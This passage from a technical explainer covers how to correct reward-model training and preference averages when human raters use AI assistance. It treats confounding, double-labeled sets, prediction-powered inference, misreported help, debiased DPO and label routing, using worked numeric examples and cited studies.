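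Without the extra term, the reward model has to fit one gap to a mixture of assisted and unassisted labels. If half the labels on the medication pair are assisted, 50 percent of all labels favor A, and the model learns that the two answers are equally good, which neither group of raters thinks.

The term d has to depend on the pair, because a constant would mean that assistance always favors whichever answer the interface calls A. But if d can take any value for any pair, the assisted labels contain no information about r. They are useful only if the effect of assistance follows a simpler pattern than the preferences do. Suppose an assistant favors long answers, and d is 0.2 for every 100 extra words. An answer that is 300 words longer then gains 0.6, which would turn an even split into about 65 to 35. The developer can estimate this rate from many pairs and subtract its effect everywhere.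 The estimate will be wrong for some pairs if the assistant favors length in answers about tax law but not in poems.

Other researchers have added terms for how a rater produced a label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a variable for whether the rater judged the item carefully or chose at random. If 20 percent of raters had chosen at random on the medication pair, support for A would fall from 73 to about 68 percent. Unlike random choices, which can only pull a result toward 50 percent, assistance can reverse it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the scores depend on the rater's state, such as stress from reading distressing material. They argue that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, though their paper presents a hypothesis without data. Averaging also does not remove the shift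 that occurs when raters share an assistant.

### When raters decide whether to get help

Raters who are allowed to ask for help will probably do so more often on hard items. The model's estimate of the effect of assistance can then reflect differences between items instead.

Suppose a project has 1,000 easy pairs, on which 80 percent of raters prefer the longer answer, and 1,000 hard pairs, on which 50 percent do. Each pair gets one label. Raters ask for help on 10 percent of the easy pairs and 60 percent of the hard ones, and the help has no effect on their choices. The 700 assisted labels favor the longer answer 54 percent of the time, and the 1,300 unassisted labels favor it 71 percent of the time. Assistance would appear to make raters less likely to prefer longer answers, but the difference arises only because they asked for help more often on hard pairs.

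Comparing assisted and unassisted labels separately for easy and hard pairs would remove the error here, but only because the example has two levels of difficulty and the developer knows how hard each pair is. In practice, a rater may ask for help because of a doubt the developer has no record of, such as a suspicion about the dose.

Random assignment removes both kinds of difference because it gives assisted and unassisted labels about the same mix of easy and hard pairs, and of suspicious and trusting raters. The developer still has to decide whether z records access to help or use of it, since some raters ignore the help. In the example where random access to a critique raised support for B from 27 to 35 percent, only 30 percent of the raters with access read it. If access affects only those who read the critique, its effect on them is 8/0.30, or about 27 percentage points. Setting z to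 1 for everyone with access would give an effect of 8 points, which is right for predicting what happens if the developer gives everyone access, but not for correcting the label of someone who read the critique.

A double-labeled set has both an assisted and an unassisted label for each item, so differences between items can't explain differences between the two kinds of label. The two labels may come from different raters, with software assigning who gets the assistance, or from one rater before and after seeing the assistance.

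### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer has 10,000 assisted labels, and 62 percent of them favor answers in style A over answers in style B. On a random sample of 500 other items, the developer collected both kinds of label. A won 61 percent of the assisted labels and 55 percent of the unassisted ones, so assistance added 6 points. The estimate of the unassisted rate for the whole project is therefore

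62 − (61 − 55) = 56 percent

The large set fixes the assisted rate to within about half a point. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the 6-point difference, which only 500 items measure. Let q be the share of those items on which the two labels disagree. For each item, the assisted label minus the unassisted one is 1, 0 or −1, so the square of this difference averages q and the difference itself averages 0.06. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

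√((q − 0.06²)/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/10,000)

The 500 unassisted labels alone give an estimate of 55 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points. The table compares the corrected estimate with this one. The effect is 6 points in every row, and the last row shows what would happen if the two labels were unrelated.

| Items that disagree | Assistance moved to A / to B | Standard error | Equivalent number of unassisted labels |
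|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 35 / 5 | 1.3 points | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 65 / 35 | 2.0 points | about 590 |
| 32% | 95 / 65 | 2.6 points | about 380 |
| 49% | 137 / 107 | 3.2 points | about 250 |

With 20 percent disagreement, 10,000 assisted labels add about as much information as 90 unassisted ones. With 32 percent, the developer would do better to ignore the assisted labels. The problem is that the effect varies across items, since its average is 6 points in every row. A developer can easily subtract a consistent effect, but when assistance moves some items toward A and nearly as many toward B, the assisted labels are weak evidence of what people would choose alone.

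The double-labeled set needs 1,000 judgments. The same number of unassisted labels alone would estimate the average with a standard error of 1.6 points. A developer who wants only this average should therefore buy more unassisted labels, unless assisted and unassisted labels agree closely. The correction makes more sense when the developer already has the assisted labels for another reason.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this kind of correction for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. They average the predictions over the large dataset and subtract the average error measured on the small one. Inaccurate predictions widen the confidence interval but don't make it invalid. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that for averages this is the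 same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. The arithmetic therefore doesn't require the plentiful measurements to come from a machine, and an assisted rater's labels can take the place of the predictions.

To protect against poor predictions, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the large dataset an adjustable weight λ. In the example the estimate becomes

55 + λ(62 − 61)

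With λ = 1 the estimate is the 56 percent above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the unassisted labels. At 20 percent disagreement the best λ is about 0.58, which gives 55.6 percent with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two kinds of label are unrelated, the best λ is 0 and the developer loses almost no precision by trying the method. Choosing λ well requires enough trusted labels. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which the adjustment helps only if the correlation between the two measurements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is about 0.04 for 500 labels and 0.19 for 30, and the correlation in the example is about 0.6.

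Another approach estimates how often the less trusted label reverses the trusted one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies both approaches to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using human labels on 10 percent of the comparisons and an LLM's labels on the rest. In the example with 20 percent disagreement, assisted raters chose A on 87 percent of the items where the unassisted label was A and on 29 percent of those where it was B. An unassisted rate of 56.7 percent would produce the observed 62 percent. The two methods' estimates differ by about a percentage point, which is less than the standard error, so the choice of method matters less than having the 500 items.

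### How closely the labels are likely to agree

Figures for AI labels give a rough idea of how much disagreement is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human choices on 68.3 percent of the comparisons in a public dataset from the same website. The roughly 32 percent disagreement is enough to make the plain correction worse than no correction in the example. The paper also describes a classifier that predicts where the LLM and the human will agree, which an analyst can use to filter out AI labels that are unlikely to match the human's. A developer could try the same with assisted labels.

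Assisted labels should match unassisted ones more closely than this, since a person still makes the choice. But people also disagree with one another. If 73 percent of raters prefer A on some pair, two unassisted raters will disagree 39 percent of the time. When different raters supply the two labels, q can therefore be high even if the assistant has no effect on the choice. Collecting several labels of each kind per item reduces this noise. Asking one rater twice also reduces it, although the first answer may influence the second.

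The closest real case of this correction on human labels comes from image recognition. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) showed at least 11 people a proposed class for each object in a set of photographs and asked them to classify it. The proposals came from people who had marked the objects earlier, so the advice was human rather than AI. To measure the proposals' influence, they also collected a small set of labels without them. People leaned toward the proposed class in some datasets, including one of kitchen objects, but hardly at all in one of street scenes. A statistical correction reduced the bias by at most about half.

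That result is a reason not to apply a correction estimated on one kind of item to another. A 6-point effect measured on questions about tone may be 0 on questions about code. Song and colleagues state the general condition that the items with trusted labels must come from the same population as the rest. If the developer double-labels only the pairs that raters flagged as difficult, the correction will be right for those pairs but wrong for the project as a whole. Weighting can fix this when the developer knows each item's chance of selection. When that chance depended on the missing label itself, every method that Song and colleagues tested gave biased estimates, including an analysis of the trusted labels alone.

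They also warn against "double-dipping", or using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it. If a developer trained the assistant on the unassisted labels in the double-labeled set, the assistant's advice would match those labels unusually well, and the measured effect of assistance would be too small for items outside that set.

A developer with no unassisted labels has fewer options. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to combine several imperfect labels per item when no trusted ones exist. The method assumes that the labels' errors are independent, given the true label and whatever else the records contain. Raters who follow the same assistant violate this assumption unless the records include what the assistant told them. A developer who saved each of the assistant's verdicts might therefore be able to use the method, but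 it would not work if raters consulted the same chatbot without disclosing it. The method also assumes that each item has a true label, which many questions of taste don't have.

### The effect of false declarations

So far the examples have assumed that the developer knows which labels are assisted. Suppose the true rates are again 61 percent for assisted and 55 percent for unassisted labels, but 5 percent of the raters who declare help didn't use any, and 25 percent of those who declare no help did. The second figure is close to the 24 percent LLM use that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated among workers who had been asked directly not to use it. If misreporting has nothing to do with which answer a rater prefers, the developer will observe

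declared assisted: 55 + 0.95 × 6 = 60.7 percent

declared unassisted: 55 + 0.25 × 6 = 56.5 percent

The measured effect is 4.2 points, although the true effect is 6, and the rate for supposedly unassisted labels is 1.5 points too high. In general, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of assisted labels, here 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Correcting the assisted labels with these figures would lower their rate only to the inflated rate of the supposedly unassisted labels.

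More data will make the developer more confident in a wrong figure. An error of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error with 500 unassisted labels, which is 2.2 points, but three times the standard error with 10,000, which is 0.5 points.

If the developer knew the two shares, it could recover the true effect by dividing 4.2 by 0.70. A supervised session, in which raters cannot consult a chatbot, is a more direct check. If raters under supervision favor A 55 percent of the time and those who declare no help favor it 56.5 percent of the time on the same items, the gap suggests hidden assistance. Detecting a gap that small would take several thousand labels in each group, though, and supervision might change how people judge. Dividing by 0.70 also fails if the raters who hide their help are the ones who follow it most closely. Someone who copies the chatbot's every verdict has more reason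 to stay silent than someone who looked up a word, so 25 percent misreporting could distort the baseline by more than 1.5 points.

### Carrying the correction into training

A reward model or chatbot has to learn from individual comparisons, so a developer can't train it on a corrected average. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the training loss. Their main method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Some pairs have a label from an AI judge and one from a person, and a larger number have only the AI label. The method minimizes

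loss on the AI-only pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the double-labeled pairs)

This has the same form as 62 − (61 − 55). If the AI judge favors longer answers, the part in parentheses measures how much that bias changes the loss, and subtracting it removes the incentive to write longer answers. If the human-labeled answers came from a different chatbot, the method gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labeled answers.

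Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the resulting chatbot can be than the best one available. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the chatbot is flexible enough to represent the best behavior but limited in complexity, and that the human-labeled data cover the kinds of answers in the AI-labeled data. The part of the limit that comes from having few human labels is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate. This part is 0.45 times its maximum at 20 percent disagreement and 0.28 times at 8 percent. Close agreement therefore matters in training for the same reason as in the average.

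In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by reversing 40 percent of the original labels at random, then restored the correct labels on 20 percent of the pairs. In one experiment they instead used a small AI model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of people, and the two agreed 62 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of the time each trained chatbot's answers beat a comparison answer. Where the researchers tried more than one randomness setting, the table gives the result for the lowest. The comparison answers and judges vary between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

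| Task and source of cheap labels | All labels pooled | DDPO | All labels accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, random reversals | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weaker AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction clearly beat pooling. But random reversals are easier to correct than an assistant's influence, because they weaken every preference without favoring any kind of answer. With the weaker judge, a more realistic source of bias, DDPO closed about 60 percent of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on accurate ones, compared with about 90 percent for dialogue with random reversals.

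Xia and colleagues tested DDPO against pooling and against fully accurate data, but not against ordinary training on the accurate 20 percent alone. For estimating an average rate, labels with 40 percent random reversals would be almost useless because their correlation with the true labels is only about 0.2, so even a well-chosen λ would reduce the variance by only about 3 percent. Training may be different, since a chatbot can learn from the variety of the extra pairs, but the experiments don't show whether correcting the less accurate labels is better than discarding them.

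Their second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new chatbot's answers. It would be hard to use with assisted raters because it requires judgments of freshly written answers throughout training. An AI system can provide these in seconds, but a developer with human raters would have to pause training for each round. DDPO works with a fixed dataset, so a developer could substitute assisted human labels for the AI labels without changing the procedure, though Xia and colleagues did not test this.

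### Training choices

Pooling assisted and unassisted labels is the simplest choice, and it is reasonable if the two differ little on items labeled both ways. Otherwise the reward model learns a mixture that depends on how many raters used assistance. If more raters start using an assistant, the model's scores will shift even though nobody's unassisted preferences have changed.

Giving assisted labels less weight reduces the influence of assistance without removing it. With 100 unassisted and 100 assisted labels on the medication pair, support for A is 50 percent if all labels count equally. Counting each assisted label as a quarter of a label raises this to 64 percent, compared with 73 percent among the unassisted labels alone. By contrast, the λ in PPI++ scales a difference that averages zero, so it introduces no bias at any value. A developer can also combine weighting with a bias correction.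 When Xia and colleagues gave the accurate labels extra weight on top of the DIPO correction, the win rate on one summarization test rose from 79.0 to 82.4 percent.

Following Coyne's advice to separate the dimensions of a judgment, a developer could train a score for accuracy on assisted labels and a score for tone on unassisted ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early example of dividing sources this way, in which Bai and colleagues trained a reward model in 2022 on harmlessness labels from an LLM and helpfulness labels from people. But adding two such scores gives more weight to the dimension on which raters agree more. If assisted raters agree on the more accurate answer 90 percent of the time, the gap between the two answers' accuracy scores is 2.2. If unassisted raters agree on the warmer answer 60 percent of the time, the gap in tone scores is 0.4.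 Accuracy would then count more than five times as much as tone. The developer should put the scores on a common scale before choosing how to weight them.

Developers should keep some unassisted labels out of training for evaluation, whatever data they train on. GPT-4 appeared much better at tagging conversations when researchers scored it against labels it had influenced, and a reward model trained on assisted labels would likewise score too high on an assisted test set. About 500 unassisted labels can measure a reward model's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points. These can't be the same 500 that the developer used for the correction, because reusing them would be another case of double-dipping. If the target is factual accuracy, the held-out labels should come from experts, since unassisted raters would count the model wrong for rejecting the overdose.

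When Liu and colleagues built the Skywork reward models, they let human raters use search engines and LLMs but kept the raters' labels apart from those made by LLMs. They trained one reward model only on verified human data, then used it with another to decide which pairs to keep from a much larger set. The human labels therefore influenced the selection of many more pairs than they covered. But the project treated all human labels as one trusted set, regardless of what help the raters had used, so it can't show whether separating assisted from unassisted labels would have improved the result.

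Routing assigns each item to one label source in advance, which avoids collecting two labels on every item. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for dividing items between human raters and GPT-4. The researchers collected both kinds of label on more than 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on different mixtures, and scored the models on the RewardBench benchmark. They then fitted a formula that predicts this score from the kinds of items sent to people, such as those with long prompts or two similar answers. The formula lets a developer compare thousands of mixtures without training a model on each.

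The best mixture used human labels for about 37 percent of the items and scored higher than human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple items may not need a person, and that the most complex may be as hard for people as for the LLM. However, the method optimizes a benchmark score, so it selects the labels that best predict which answers RewardBench counts as good. A developer trying to measure a community's tastes could discard the human labels that differ most from the benchmark.

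*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that the Ai2 experiments tested reward models and their use in picking the best of several answers, but left open whether the gains carry over to DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper's own method uses a limited number of human labels for selected comparisons and an AI system's estimated probabilities for the rest, then trains with DPO on both. The method is meant to represent groups with different preferences, so the paper judges an allocation of human labels by how well the resulting model serves all the groups.

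These studies mostly compared human labels with AI labels. The next table separates that evidence from tests on people who had seen advice.

| Choice | Human and AI labels | Assisted human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Worse than correction (Xia and colleagues) | Used by Liu and colleagues, without a comparison |
| Extra weight for trusted labels | Small gains on top of correction (Xia and colleagues) | Not tested |
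| Correction from a double-labeled set | Better than pooling (Xia and colleagues) | Tested on image labels with human advice (Penquitt and colleagues) |
| Separate scores by dimension | Used for harmlessness and helpfulness | Not tested |
| Unassisted labels for evaluation | Standard practice | Changed GPT-4's apparent accuracy on tags |
| Routing | Better reward models (Miranda) | Small gains in label accuracy, no model trained (Shi and colleagues) |

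Routing certain questions to assisted raters would also bring back the confounding that random assignment removes. If every medical question goes to raters with a critique panel, the dataset contains no unassisted medical labels, and the model can't separate r from d on those questions. Sending a random 5 percent of medical questions to unassisted raters would allow assisted and unassisted labels to be compared, and the developer could count each of those unassisted labels 20 times when estimating the average for all medical questions.
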